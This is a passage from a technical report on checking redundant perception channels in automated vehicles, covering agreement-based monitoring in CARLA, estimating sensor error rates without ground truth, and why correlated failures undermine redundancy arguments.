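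The software raised 103 alarms for the two tailgating hazards, and 87 of them matched the combined display, a precision of 84%. Precision against ground truth was at most 72%. The software could not have found more real hazards in a town than the simulator showed there, and applying this limit to each town and hazard type leaves at most 74 real hazards among the 103 alarms.

For inconsistent location, the thesis gives no count from the simulator, although the simulator has the vehicle's exact position. The person appears to have judged these cases by fluctuations in the score. In one of the misses, for example, the score fluctuated but stayed just within its limit. The precision of 100% therefore means that the person also noticed every fluctuation the software flagged.

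The results may also be optimistic, because Selva Kumar tuned the thresholds by hand and describes no separate set of routes for testing them.

The counts of threshold violations are even harder to interpret. The thesis lists 60 violations for the object count score, although it sets no threshold for that score. It also lists 92 for the comfort of past driving, which is missing from its table of thresholds, but the comfort counts for the individual towns add up to only 72.

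The object area score never fell below its threshold. Selva Kumar takes this as a sign that both programs estimate sizes reliably, but the score would be just as high if both made every truck a metre too short.

In the fourth town, the vehicle hit an object ahead and stayed there. Both programs continued to plan paths, and almost all the scores became steady, though the object count changed as other vehicles passed. The thesis presents this as a success for monitoring, and the unusual steadiness may have helped draw attention to the recording. However, the collision was discovered only by manual inspection, and an alarm that responds to low similarity would not go off if the two channels still agreed after a crash. The scores were more useful in the sixth town, where the vehicle left the road and got stuck. The planned-path score between the channels dropped repeatedly as the system tried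 to find a way out.

### A second result of 87%

Hanselaar, Venkatesha Prasad and Silvas (2025), in *Online Automotive Hazardous Scenario Identification*, also report that their software found 87% of hazards, as judged by the simulation operator. This one-page conference abstract describes tests of LAV and TransFuser in CARLA that used only the object count, ego location and safety scores.

The two results may or may not come from the same recordings. The software in the thesis raised 16, 26, 18, 28, 18 and 14 alarms in the six towns, while the abstract lists 32, 26, 28, 15, 10 and 14 issues on its six routes. The thesis reports 17 correctly identified cases of inconsistent location, and the abstract reports six location issues. New runs or a different way of counting could explain the difference. Either way, the simulator, driving programs and basic method are the same, so the second 87%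 does not independently confirm the first.

The abstract also breaks down 125 issues by cause: 67 from motion planning, 49 from the world model, six from location and three unexplained. It reports that the operator judged 48% of the identified hazards unrealistic. Hanselaar and colleagues attribute these hazards to LAV's overly conservative world model.

A score can therefore have high recall even when a large share of its alarms are false. These alarms can still be useful to engineers, because a ghost object that appears repeatedly is a defect worth fixing. Hanselaar and colleagues argue that engineers could miss such glaring issues if they didn't compare channels.

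### Disagreement without error

Two channels can disagree even when both are right. Fu and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that one channel plans to pass on the left and the other on the right. If the paths are three metres apart beside the obstacle, and both channels plan to pass it at the same point, the planned-path score is at most 0.25, below the threshold of 0.5. Both plans would be safe under the risk check in both world models, so it would not raise an alarm.

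Differences of this kind come from using diverse channels. Redundant systems can give different outputs even when all of them work correctly, which engineers call replica indeterminism. Channels with different sensors and algorithms seldom produce identical object lists or paths, so a vote that requires exact matches is unsuitable. A vote with a wide tolerance would also let real errors through.

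Reacting to every difference can be dangerous. *The Safety Shell* discusses an earlier design that hands control to a simple fallback system when two world models differ. Many of the differences that trigger the switch are insignificant, but the fallback still stops the vehicle, which is unsafe in the fast lane of a highway.

In the thesis, many disagreements came from known differences between the programs. Their paths often differed slightly in turns. Selva Kumar also reports that TransFuser, unlike LAV, could not detect stop signs, which he says is why it kept planning a path while the vehicle stood at a red light. A plan to drive through a red light is an error, but the developers already knew about this limitation, and the alarm recurred at one light after another. They could exclude such places from the comparison, but they would then miss any new errors there.

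### Which channel is wrong?

According to the abstract, TransFuser failed to detect pedestrians and LAV reported hazards that did not exist. These opposite faults can look alike in a comparison because either one can leave an object in LAV's world model that is missing from TransFuser's. Telling them apart takes outside information, which in these experiments came from the simulator and the person watching it. *The Safety Shell* points out that on the road, neither channel measures the ground truth directly.

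A researcher can attribute results to the wrong system even when a simulator is available for checking. For one night scene in the fourth town, Selva Kumar writes in the text of the thesis that TransFuser reported objects beside the road and LAV did not, but writes in the caption that LAV reported them. Selva Kumar also attributes the poor detection in the dark to TransFuser in one section and to LAV in another.

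With three channels, the vehicle can ignore one that disagrees with the other two and keep using those two. The majority is more likely to be right only if one channel errs alone more often than two make the same error together, and the votes do not measure how often either happens.

The result also depends on what the channels vote on. Fu and colleagues describe a scene in which a child crosses the street. Only the red and blue channels detect the child, and only the red channel plans to stop. The blue and green channels plan to drive on. A vote on the objects would correctly include the child, but a vote on the plans would result in driving on. The risk check catches this error because the blue channel's plan is dangerous in its own world model.

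As one remedy, Fu and colleagues suggest having more confidence in a match if it occurs several times in a row. This filters out brief errors, such as a ghost that appears in a single frame. It helps less against lasting errors, and they note in their own classification that missed and ghost objects can persist for several seconds. At ten comparisons a second, two channels that both overlook a pedestrian for three seconds would agree thirty times in a row.

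## When can agreement rates be turned into error rates?

Thirty agreements in a row would be strong evidence only if the two channels seldom made the same error. Comparing the channels doesn't directly measure how often this happens, but engineers can calculate it from agreement rates if they make certain assumptions about the errors. These assumptions are easiest to state for channels that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pedestrian is on the crossing.

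### What two channels reveal

Channel A's error rate is the share of frames on which only A is wrong, plus the joint error rate *J*, the share on which both are wrong. B's error rate has the same two parts. The frames on which exactly one channel is wrong are the disagreements, so with a disagreement rate *d*, the two error rates add up to *d* + 2*J*. Half of this sum gives

mean error rate = *d*/2 + *J*

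For the two channels that agreed on 990 of 1,000 frames, *d* is 1% and the mean error rate is at least 0.5%, with equality if the channels are never wrong on the same frame. If both are wrong on 20 of the 990 frames where they agree, the mean error rate is 2.5%, and if both are wrong on all 990, it is 99.5%. The agreement rate is the same in all three cases, so disagreement gives a lower bound on the mean error rate but no useful upper bound.

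The error rates of the two channels cannot differ by more than the disagreement rate *d*, because frames that both channels get wrong add equally to both rates. If *d* is 1% and a labelled test has shown that A is wrong on 3% of these frames, B must be wrong on between 2% and 4% of them.

The lower bound also holds for richer outputs if each frame has only one right answer. It fails if two different outputs can both be right, as with the two plans that pass an obstacle on opposite sides, or if the tolerance for a match is too strict.

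If the errors are independent, the joint error rate is the product of the two channels' error rates. If the channels also have the same error rate *e*, the disagreement rate is *d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*), so a disagreement rate of 1% gives an error rate of 0.5025% and 25 joint errors per million frames. But the disagreement rate would also be 1% if A were perfect and B were wrong on 1% of frames, so it cannot determine the two error rates by itself. If both channels are right more often than wrong, though, independence implies that neither has an error rate above 1%.

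### The three-channel solution

A third channel provides three agreement rates, one for each pair, and there are three unknown error rates. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and symmetric, meaning that each channel is as likely to be wrong when a pedestrian is present as when the crossing is empty. Channels 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

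*a*₁₂ = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₁*e*₂

The equation becomes simpler with *c* = 1 − 2*e*, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A perfect channel has a *c* of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a *c* of 0. Substituting *c* for *e* gives

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = *c*₁*c*₂

The other two pairs have equations of the same form. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include channel 1 gives *c*₁²*c*₂*c*₃, and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair removes *c*₂*c*₃:

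*c*₁ = √[(2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1)/(2*a*₂₃ − 1)]

Suppose the true error rates are 2%, 5% and 10%, so the values of *c* are 0.96, 0.90 and 0.80. An engineer without labels would measure the following.

| Pair | Agreement rate *a* | 2*a* − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.932 | 0.864 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.884 | 0.768 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.860 | 0.720 |

For channel 1, the formula gives √(0.864 × 0.768/0.720) = √0.9216 = 0.96, which corresponds to an error rate of 2%. The same calculation gives 5% and 10% for the other channels. Channel 1 has the lowest error rate because the two pairs that agree most often both include it.

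The square root also has a negative solution. Channels with error rates of 98%, 95% and 90% would produce exactly the same agreement rates, since they would agree on wrong answers as often as the good channels agree on right ones. The calculation therefore also assumes that the channels beat chance. Knowing this about one channel is enough, because the signs of all three *c* values change together. The assumption is mild over a whole journey, but less safe if the engineer applies the formula only to difficult frames, such as those with half-hidden pedestrians at night, where every channel could be wrong more often than right.

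The formula is also sensitive to sampling error. If the agreement rate between channels 2 and 3 were 0.870 instead of 0.860, the estimated error rate for channel 1 would rise from 2% to 2.7%. At 0.850, it would fall to 1.3%. Deviations of this size are normal in a sample of 1,000 independent frames, and neighbouring frames from one journey are strongly correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent frames. At 0.83, *c*₁ would be greater than 1 and the estimated error rate would be negative, which means the sample is too small or an assumption is false.

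### Separate rates for misses and false alarms

Symmetric errors are unlikely in practice. A developer can make a detector more sensitive, so that it misses fewer pedestrians but raises more false alarms, and the two kinds of error have different consequences on the road. A more realistic model gives each channel a miss rate for frames with a pedestrian and a false-alarm rate for frames without one. Independence now means that in frames with a pedestrian, a miss by one channel does not change the probability of a miss by another, and that the same holds for false alarms in frames without one.

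With *n* channels, this model has 2*n* + 1 unknowns: two rates per channel and the share of frames that contain a pedestrian. The data are the shares of frames with each pattern of answers. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns, but their shares add up to 1, so only 2ⁿ − 1 shares are independent.

| Channels | Unknowns | Observable quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

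Three channels are the minimum needed to turn agreement rates into error rates. In the following example, 100,000 of a million frames show a pedestrian. Channels A, B and C miss 10%, 20% and 30% of the pedestrians, and raise false alarms on 1%, 2% and 5% of the other frames.

| Channels that report a pedestrian | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50,400 | 9 | 50,409 |
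| A and B | 21,600 | 171 | 21,771 |
| A and C | 12,600 | 441 | 13,041 |
| B and C | 5,600 | 891 | 6,491 |
| A only | 5,400 | 8,379 | 13,779 |
| B only | 2,400 | 16,929 | 19,329 |
| C only | 1,400 | 43,659 | 45,059 |
| none | 600 | 829,521 | 830,121 |

The comparison provides only the last column, and the task is to find the rates that would produce it. The expectation-maximization algorithm is often used for this. It starts with guessed rates and uses them to calculate, for each pattern, the probability that a pedestrian is present. It then uses these probabilities as partial labels to compute new rates, and repeats both steps until the rates stop changing. With the correct rates, the probability of a pedestrian is 39% if only A reports one, 3% if only C does, and 86% if B and C do but A does not.

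A simpler approach, which Hoss and colleagues discuss as a source of reference data, is to take the majority vote as the truth. In this example, the vote makes the channels look better at finding pedestrians than they are. Their miss rates come out at 7.1%, 14.2% and 23.7% instead of 10%, 20% and 30%, because the vote discards the 9,800 pedestrians that at least two channels missed, and these are the frames with the most misses.

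The symmetric formula does fairly well on the same data, giving overall error rates of 2.0%, 3.4% and 7.0% when the true rates are 1.9%, 3.8% and 7.5%. However, the overall rate can be misleading. The channel with a rate of about 2% misses one pedestrian in ten, and its overall rate is low only because most of the frames are empty.

The bottom row contains the 600 pedestrians that all three channels missed. This number is inferred by multiplying the three miss rates, not by finding the missed pedestrians among the 830,121 frames on which no channel reports anything. Its accuracy therefore depends on whether the channels miss pedestrians independently.

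Even when there are enough equations, they can have more than one solution. The patterns in the table would be the same if pedestrians were present on 90% of the frames, A missed 99% of them and raised false alarms on 90% of the remaining frames, and the error rates of B and C were reversed in the same way. As before, knowing that a channel beats chance rules this out. The equations also have no unique solution if the output of one of the three channels is random, because that channel adds no information about the pedestrian.

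Four channels give 15 measured shares and only nine unknown rates, so the model can be partly tested. If no set of rates reproduces the shares to within sampling error, the model is wrong, and correlated errors are a likely reason. A good fit is weaker evidence that the model is right. For example, if all four channels miss every pedestrian in thick fog, those frames look the same as empty ones in the data, so the model fits just as well despite the shared errors.

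Engineers with only two channels can learn more by splitting the data. If pedestrians are more common on one group of roads than on another, and each channel has the same miss and false-alarm rates in both, there are six unknowns and six observable quantities. Equal rates are hard to defend for, say, city streets and motorways, because speeds, distances and backgrounds differ. Instead of independent errors, other methods assume calibrated confidence, meaning that a channel is right nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence.

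### Three signals in production cars

In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) applied the seven-unknown model to cars with lane keeping assist. They credit the method to medical statistics, where Hui and Walter (1980) published a way to estimate the error rates of diagnostic tests. A doctor with several imperfect tests but no certain diagnosis is in much the same position as an engineer with several channels but no labels.

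The cars' dashboards show whether the lane keeping system currently detects the lane markings. Yang and colleagues wanted to know how often the display fails to report that the markings have become hard to perceive. No ground truth exists for this, since it depends on wear, lighting, weather and the camera, and it changes continuously. They used three signals:

- the status on the dashboard, which is either "detected" or "not detected"
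- the confidence of openpilot's lane detection, running on a separate device behind the windscreen, which counts as low when it is below 0.5
- the driver's steering, which counts as a response if the torque within the next three seconds exceeds the 95th percentile for that vehicle

The data cover 37,353 seconds of driving in 13 vehicle models from three manufacturers, drawn from a collection of drives that were difficult for lane keeping. The model estimated that the markings were hard to perceive in 13% of these seconds.

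| Signal | Hard-to-perceive seconds flagged | False alarms in other seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard status | 47% | 16% |
| openpilot's confidence | 80% | 1% |
| Driver's steering | 29% | 6% |

The model estimates that the dashboard misses more than half of the difficult seconds. The share it reports varies by manufacturer, from 44% for Hyundai and 46% for Toyota to 79% for Honda.

The estimates are fairly imprecise for such a large sample. The 95% confidence interval for the 47% runs from 34% to 62%. It is this wide because Yang and colleagues resampled whole routes, which accounts for the similarity between seconds from the same drive. When they kept only every fifth second, the estimate rose slightly, to 49%, as one would expect if neighbouring seconds mostly repeat one another.

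The third signal, hard steering, raises a more serious doubt because drivers have to steer hard in sharp turns, where openpilot's confidence is often low. When the dashboard reported "detected", hard steering was about four times as common after seconds in which openpilot's confidence was low as after seconds in which it was not. The difference disappeared once Yang and colleagues controlled for how sharply the planned path turned. Turns therefore probably explain much of the match between low confidence and hard steering. If so, the hidden state that the model infers may partly reflect sharp turns rather than markings that are hard to perceive.

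Yang and colleagues answer that the 47% does not depend on the steering signal. As evidence, they cite a figure that requires no model: the dashboard reported "not detected" in 45% of the seconds when openpilot's confidence was low. But this figure takes openpilot as the reference. The model produces nearly the same figure because it estimates that openpilot almost never raises a false alarm. The similarity shows how heavily the estimate relies on one camera system, whose low confidence during a turn may be a poor indication of what the car's own camera could detect.

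The model has seven unknowns and is fitted to seven observable quantities, so a good fit cannot show that its assumptions hold. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that three signals are too few to estimate how strongly errors are correlated. When they refitted the model with several assumed correlations between the dashboard and openpilot, the estimate of 47% fell to between 39% and 45%. They did not repeat this for openpilot and the driver's steering, the pair that sharp turns affect most. They leave a comparison with human labels for future work.

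### Learning sensor reliability from a fleet

With more than three channels, the model can include some correlation. Engineers at the Technical University of Munich and Audi have developed such a method for the sensors of automated vehicles. In their method, each sensor is a channel with its own software, which produces a list of objects before the vehicle combines the lists. Audi also funded the project, according to the ERA Group's *Reliability assessment of environment perception sensors*.

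*Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a conference paper on validating the perception of automated vehicles, explains why error rates for single sensors are worth knowing. Its hypothetical target is one fatal accident per billion hours, the limit for catastrophic accidents in civil aviation. Demonstrating this directly would take about two billion hours of driving without a fatal accident.

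Suppose instead that a vehicle has three sensors and accepts an object only if at least two of them report it. The vote then fails only if at least two sensors report the same ghost object or miss the same real one. If each sensor makes each kind of error with a small probability *p* in a given half-second, and the errors are independent, the probability of either kind of failure is about 3*p*². One failure per billion hours is 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ per half-second, which allows a *p* of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly 1.5 errors of each kind per sensor in 1,000 hours. Berk and colleagues consider a test on the order of 1,000 hours sufficient to demonstrate that error rate.

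This large saving depends on the sensors erring independently. If they always err together, each sensor has to meet the original target of one error per billion hours. Berk and colleagues expect errors in radar, cameras and lidar to be only weakly dependent because these sensors measure different physical quantities. They give no measurements to support this, and list the dependence as a subject for further research.

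Even a test of 1,000 hours contains 7.2 million half-second steps, and somebody has to find the one or two errors among them. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) ask in the subtitle of *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* whether this requires a reference truth. According to the 2018 summary, engineers can learn the correct error rates without one if their statistical model adequately describes the dependence between the sensors. *Exploiting Redundancy for Reliability Analysis of Sensor Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) covers the same use of redundant sensors.

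The method first turns the object lists into yes-or-no answers. Engineers choose a limited area around the vehicle and record, at each time step, whether each sensor reports at least one object there. With five sensors, there are 32 possible patterns of answers. Whether the area really contains an object is a hidden variable, and the model gives the probability of each pattern as

Pr(pattern) = *p*ₒ Pr(pattern given an object) + (1 − *p*ₒ) Pr(pattern given no object)

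where *p*ₒ is the share of time steps with an object in the area. The two conditional probabilities depend on each sensor's detection and false-alarm rates, along with further parameters for the dependence between sensors. If the errors are independent, this is the model from the worked example.

Berk and colleagues estimate the parameters with Bayesian inference. They start with a distribution of plausible values before the test, then narrow it using the observed patterns. This gives a range of values for each rate, with a probability attached, so a safety argument can use the pessimistic end of the range rather than a single best estimate. However, the range covers only the uncertainty within the model, and it can be narrow and wrong if the sensors depend on one another in a way the model leaves out.

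The detection and false-alarm rates are probabilities per time step, whereas a safety target is a rate per hour. To convert a miss rate, Berk and colleagues multiply it by the share of time steps with an object and divide by the length of a step. In the worked example, channel A misses 10% of pedestrians, who are present in 10% of time steps. With half-second steps, this comes to 72 misses an hour, almost 50,000 times as many as the voting scheme allows. Many systems accept an object only after several detections in a row, so Berk and colleagues suggest making the step as long as that sequence, arguing that shorter errors would not affect the vehicle.

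### How much dependence can a model include?

Berk and colleagues calculate the sensor requirements with the beta-binomial model, in which the probability of an error varies from one time step to the next but is the same for every sensor within a step. Some steps are therefore difficult for all the sensors. For each kind of error, a number *ρ* describes the strength of this effect. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the sensors always err together. For rare errors, it is roughly the probability that a second sensor errs, given that the first one has. The group had already considered dependent failures when planning sensor tests in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017).

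Using one value of *ρ* for all sensor pairs is a strong simplification, since two cameras probably share more errors than a camera and a radar. Berk and colleagues also point out that the model cannot represent some extreme kinds of dependence.

Each parameter added to a model that estimates error rates without labels uses up some of the information in the patterns. With one correlation for misses and one for false alarms, three sensors have nine unknowns but only seven observable quantities, while four sensors have 11 unknowns and 15 observable quantities. If every pair of sensors has its own two correlations, four sensors are too few, because there are 21 unknowns. Five sensors then have 31 unknowns and 31 observable quantities, which leaves none to test the model with. Adding correlations among three or more sensors would require more observable quantities than five sensors can supply.

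Bayesian inference still produces an answer when there are too many unknowns for the agreement rates to settle, but the prior distribution then determines part of that answer, however many kilometres the fleet drives. If an engineer chooses a prior that assumes weak correlations, the estimates of joint errors will stay low.

In the 2018 paper, Berk and colleagues illustrated the method by comparing the estimated rates of two simulated sensors with their true rates. This kind of experiment can reveal mistakes in the calculation and show how much data it needs, but it can't show that the errors of real sensors follow the model, because whoever writes the simulation decides how the errors depend on one another.

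### Tests on recorded drives

Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, applied the method to real data. They selected an area where the fields of view of five sensors overlap and used a basic association method to match the objects the sensors reported. They used high-resolution lidar and human labelling for ground truth, then compared the reliabilities the model estimated without labels with those calculated from the labels.

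The estimates were not exact but were of the same order of magnitude as the labelled results. This is encouraging for a method that uses no labels, and it would be enough to tell a poor sensor from a good one, but it is less helpful for a safety argument. Suppose a sensor's true miss rate is 2% and the estimate is 5%. With three such independent sensors and a two-out-of-three vote, the system would miss 0.12% of objects at the true rate and 0.73% at the estimated rate, about six times as many. If the true rate were instead 5% and the estimate 2%, the system would miss about six times as many objects as estimated.

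In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) ran a later test using object data derived from the Waymo dataset. They added a step that converts the object lists into a map of where objects are present or absent. Their estimates were close to the true reliabilities, but the results were not robust to changes in the parameters.

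Converting detections to yes-or-no answers can go wrong in several ways. If a car stands at the edge of the chosen area, one sensor may place it just inside and another just outside, although both have located it to within half a metre. The model can then treat the difference only as a miss or a false alarm. In a larger area, a smaller share of objects lies near the edge, but the area is more likely to contain several objects at once. If detecting one object is enough for a yes, a sensor that detects a parked car but misses the pedestrian next to it is counted as correct.

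Some of these errors would affect several sensors at once. A car at the edge of the area is a borderline case for all of them, and a busy area gives every sensor more chances to be right for the wrong reason. The conversion can therefore create correlations that were not in the original object lists, or hide misses in those lists.

Kryda and colleagues could tell which of their 2023 estimates were close because they had a reference for the same drives. A fleet operator without one would get a different set of error rates for each choice of parameters and could not tell which set was accurate.

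## How much independence is needed, and can it be shown?

The three-channel formula gave the right error rates of 2%, 5% and 10% because the channels in that example erred independently. Suppose instead that a common cause, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, makes all three channels wrong on 3% of frames, and that they err independently at the same rates on the other 97%.

### A shared failure that raises agreement

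The channels output only yes or no, so on the affected frames all three produce the same wrong output and every pair agrees. The agreement rate between channels 1 and 2 rises from 0.932 to 0.97 × 0.932 + 0.03, or 0.934. The other two rates rise to 0.887 and 0.864. Putting these rates into the formula gives the estimates in the third column.

| Channel | Error rate without the common cause | Estimate with the common cause | True error rate with the common cause |
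|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.95% | 4.94% |
| 2 | 5% | 4.84% | 7.85% |
| 3 | 10% | 9.68% | 12.70% |

The estimated error rates have fallen slightly even though every channel has become less accurate. The gap between the estimated and true rates widens as the common cause becomes more frequent. If it affected 10% of frames, the estimate for channel 1 would fall to 1.83% while its true error rate rose to 11.8%.

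The formula goes wrong because it treats the additional agreement as a sign of accuracy. On a different journey, the same 3% of frames might be so easy that all three channels are always right. Channel 1 would then have an error rate of 1.94%, and the agreement rates would be the same as with the common cause. The formula therefore gives 1.95% for both journeys, which is nearly correct for the easy one but badly wrong for the one with the common cause.

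A fourth channel would allow a check on the formula. If errors are independent, multiplying 2*a* − 1 for channels 1 and 2 by 2*a* − 1 for channels 3 and 4 gives *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃*c*₄, and so does any other way of dividing the four channels into two pairs. Suppose the fourth channel is wrong on 20% of ordinary frames and also fails on the 3%. The three possible pairings then give products of 0.4302, 0.4292 and 0.4288, and it would take a very large sample to detect the difference. Even then, the difference would show only that some frames are unusual, because 3% of very easy frames would produce the same three products.

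### What agreement cannot exclude

The same problem affects every method that uses only the channels' outputs. However many channels report an empty crossing, their recorded outputs are the same whether the crossing was empty or they all missed a pedestrian. Every such method therefore gives the same result in both cases, whether it is a similarity score, a majority vote, a fitted statistical model or a neural network.

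On any frame where the channels agree, they could all be right or all make the same error, so with an agreement rate of 99%, the matching error rate could be anything from zero to 99%. A longer recording gives a more precise estimate of the agreement rate but does not narrow this range. Statistical methods get a definite answer by adding an assumption, such as independence, which lets an engineer infer from the disagreements how many joint errors to expect among the agreements.

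Channels that were wrong on most frames would soon cause a crash, so an absence of crashes is evidence that they are not. This evidence comes from outside the comparison between channels, and it rules out only high rates of certain errors. For example, if both channels miss a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, there may be no consequence. A safety argument has to rule out errors so rare that thousands of hours without a crash are weak evidence against them.

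Some assumptions are much safer than others. If both channels suddenly report a pedestrian in the middle of the road, both probably missed the pedestrian a moment earlier, because walking there takes time. This inference relies on an assumption about how pedestrians move, not about how channels err. It cannot reveal a pedestrian whom neither channel ever reports.

### Why separately built channels fail together

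A developer can't infer that two channels make unrelated mistakes just because two teams wrote their software without contact. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, where they considered several versions of a program that separate teams write to the same specification.

In their model, each input has a difficulty *θ*, which is the probability that a newly written version fails on it. Because the teams work separately, the probability that two versions both fail on a given input is *θ*². The joint error rate is the average of *θ*² over all inputs:

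joint error rate = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is what independence predicts. Unless all inputs are equally difficult, the variance is positive and the versions fail together more often than independence predicts. This can happen even if the teams share no code or ideas.

Some driving inputs are much harder than others. Suppose each of two channels has an error probability of 0.001 on 99% of frames and 0.5 on the remaining 1%, for instance because a pedestrian is half hidden at night. Each channel's overall error rate is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.599%. If the channels' errors were independent across all frames, the expected number of joint errors would be about 36 per million frames. If the errors are independent only within the easy frames and within the difficult frames, the expected number is about 2,501, roughly 70 times as many, and all but about one of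 them occur on the difficult frames.

When one channel is wrong, the frame is probably difficult, so the other channel is also wrong 42% of the time. For the same reason, adding a third channel of the same kind only halves the number of frames on which every channel is wrong, from 2,501 to about 1,250 per million. If the channels' errors were independent, it would divide that number by 167.

An engineer with two of these channels and no labels would see them disagree on 0.70% of frames. Assuming the channels err independently and at equal rates, the engineer would infer an error rate of 0.35% and 12 joint errors per million frames. The true error rate is less than twice the inferred rate, but the true number of joint errors is about 200 times the inferred number.

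If the engineer could identify the difficult frames, the calculation would work separately for those frames and for the rest. Darkness and rain are easy to record, but an unusual object or a confusing background may not be. Gottschalk and colleagues grouped images by how uncertain the neural networks were about them, but the networks' errors were still correlated within every group.

### Channels with different difficulties

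Shared failures should be less common if different frames are difficult for different channels. *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods, where an input's difficulty can depend on the method. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures whether inputs that are difficult for one method also tend to be difficult for the other. This covariance can be negative, in which case the two channels fail together less often than independence predicts.

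In the driving example, each channel has difficulty with 1% of frames. The number of joint errors depends on how many of these frames the channels share.

| Share of one channel's difficult frames that are also difficult for the other | Joint errors per million frames | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 0.3 times |
| 1% | 36 | the same |
| 10% | 260 | 7 times |
| all | 2,501 | 70 times |

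This is the theoretical case for combining a camera with radar instead of adding a second camera. It also shows that the two channels must have very few difficult frames in common. If only a tenth of the frames that are difficult for the camera are also difficult for the radar, there are seven times as many joint errors as under independence.

### How low does the correlation have to be?

Gottschalk and colleagues measure the dependence between two channels with the Pearson correlation *ρ* of their errors. Each channel has a variable that equals 1 when the channel is wrong and 0 when it is right, and *ρ* is the correlation between these two variables. If both channels have the error rate *p*, the joint error rate is exactly *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). For rare errors, 1 − *p* is close to 1, which gives

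joint error rate ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

The second term is the joint error rate expected if the channels were independent. When errors are rare, even a small correlation makes the first term much larger. If *p* is one in a million and *ρ* is 0.01, the first term is 10,000 times as large as the second. About one in a hundred of one channel's errors then coincides with an error by the other, so adding the second channel reduces the error rate by a factor of about 100, even if *p* is smaller still.

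Using two independent channels greatly reduces the labelled data a safety test needs. In the favourable case that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, where perception may cause one fatal accident in five billion kilometres, testing it directly takes 1.5 trillion frames. With two independent channels, the vehicle fails only if both do, so each may fail once in about 71,000 kilometres, the square root of five billion. Each channel then has to be tested over about 261,000 kilometres without a failure. This distance reflects a stricter confidence level, since both tests have to be right. At 100 frames per kilometre and with separate test data for each channel, the total is 52.2 million frames.

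With a correlation of 0.01, each channel may fail only once in 50 million kilometres, and the total number of frames to label rises to 36.9 billion. At the lowest labelling cost that Gottschalk and colleagues assume, 0.775 euros a frame, this raises the bill from about 40 million to about 29 billion euros.

| Test | Frames, favourable case | Frames, unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system, tested directly | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
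| Two independent channels | 52.2 million | 98.9 billion |
| Two channels, correlation 0.01 | 36.9 billion | 494 trillion |
| Three independent channels | 1.54 million | 1.95 billion |
| Three channels, correlations of 0.01 | 5.04 billion | 94 trillion |

Redundancy therefore still saves a lot of testing when errors are slightly correlated, but far less than if they were independent. To keep most of the saving that independence would give, two channels need an error correlation no larger than *p*, about 0.000014 here. Gottschalk and colleagues remark that even a correlation as low as 0.01 is rare in nature, and the neural networks they tested had correlations at least ten times that.

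### What would it take to prove a low correlation?

A developer could try to measure the correlation on labelled data. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much this would take in the best case, in which the true correlation is zero. The estimate from *N* independent trials then has a standard error of about 1/√*N*. To show that the correlation is below *p*, the margin of error *z*/√*N* has to be smaller than *p*, where *z* depends on the confidence level. Since *p* is the square root of the tolerable failure rate *p*_tol, this requires

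*N* ≈ *z*²/*p*_tol

Gottschalk and colleagues use a *z*² of 2.7 for 95% confidence, which makes *N* 13.5 billion kilometres, or 1.35 trillion frames, in the favourable case. But 2.7 is the value for a one-sided test, and their formula describes a two-sided one. The two-sided value is 3.8, which raises *N* to 1.9 trillion frames. With either value, proving that the shortcut is valid takes about as much labelled data as testing the whole system directly.

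A simpler calculation gives the same result and shows why a different design does not avoid it. Concluding with 95% confidence that less than a share *r* of channel A's failures coincide with a failure of B requires observing about 3/*r* failures of A, none of which coincide with one of B. If A fails once in 1/*p* kilometres, collecting that many failures takes about 3/(*rp*) kilometres. But *rp* is the joint failure rate, which has to be below *p*_tol, so the test takes at least 3/*p*_tol kilometres. If A fails less often, a larger *r* is acceptable, but the failures also take longer to collect.

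If each channel fails once in 71,000 kilometres, the developer would need about 212,000 failures of channel A, none of them shared by the other channel. Each failure could kill someone if the other channel did not prevent it, so the developer would have to collect them from recorded drives or with a human at the wheel.

Developers could instead study frequent, minor errors, such as brief misses of distant cars, and assume that dangerous errors are no more correlated. They could quickly collect thousands of minor errors and check whether the channels share many of them. A high correlation would be a clear warning, but a low one would be less conclusive because the rare conditions that cause dangerous errors may also be those that affect both channels.

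### Mobileye's approximate independence

Mobileye, which supplies chips and software for driver assistance, relies on independence to make the safety of automated vehicles testable. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced this approach, sets a target of at most one accident that is the automated vehicle's fault per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, which the paper equates to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

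The paper proposes three sensing systems, each based on a different technology. Each system decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the vehicle follows the majority, so it can respond to the wrong assessment only if at least two systems make the same mistake.

The paper does not require the errors to be strictly independent. It requires only that for any two systems,

Pr(both wrong) ≤ *c* × Pr(first wrong) × Pr(second wrong)

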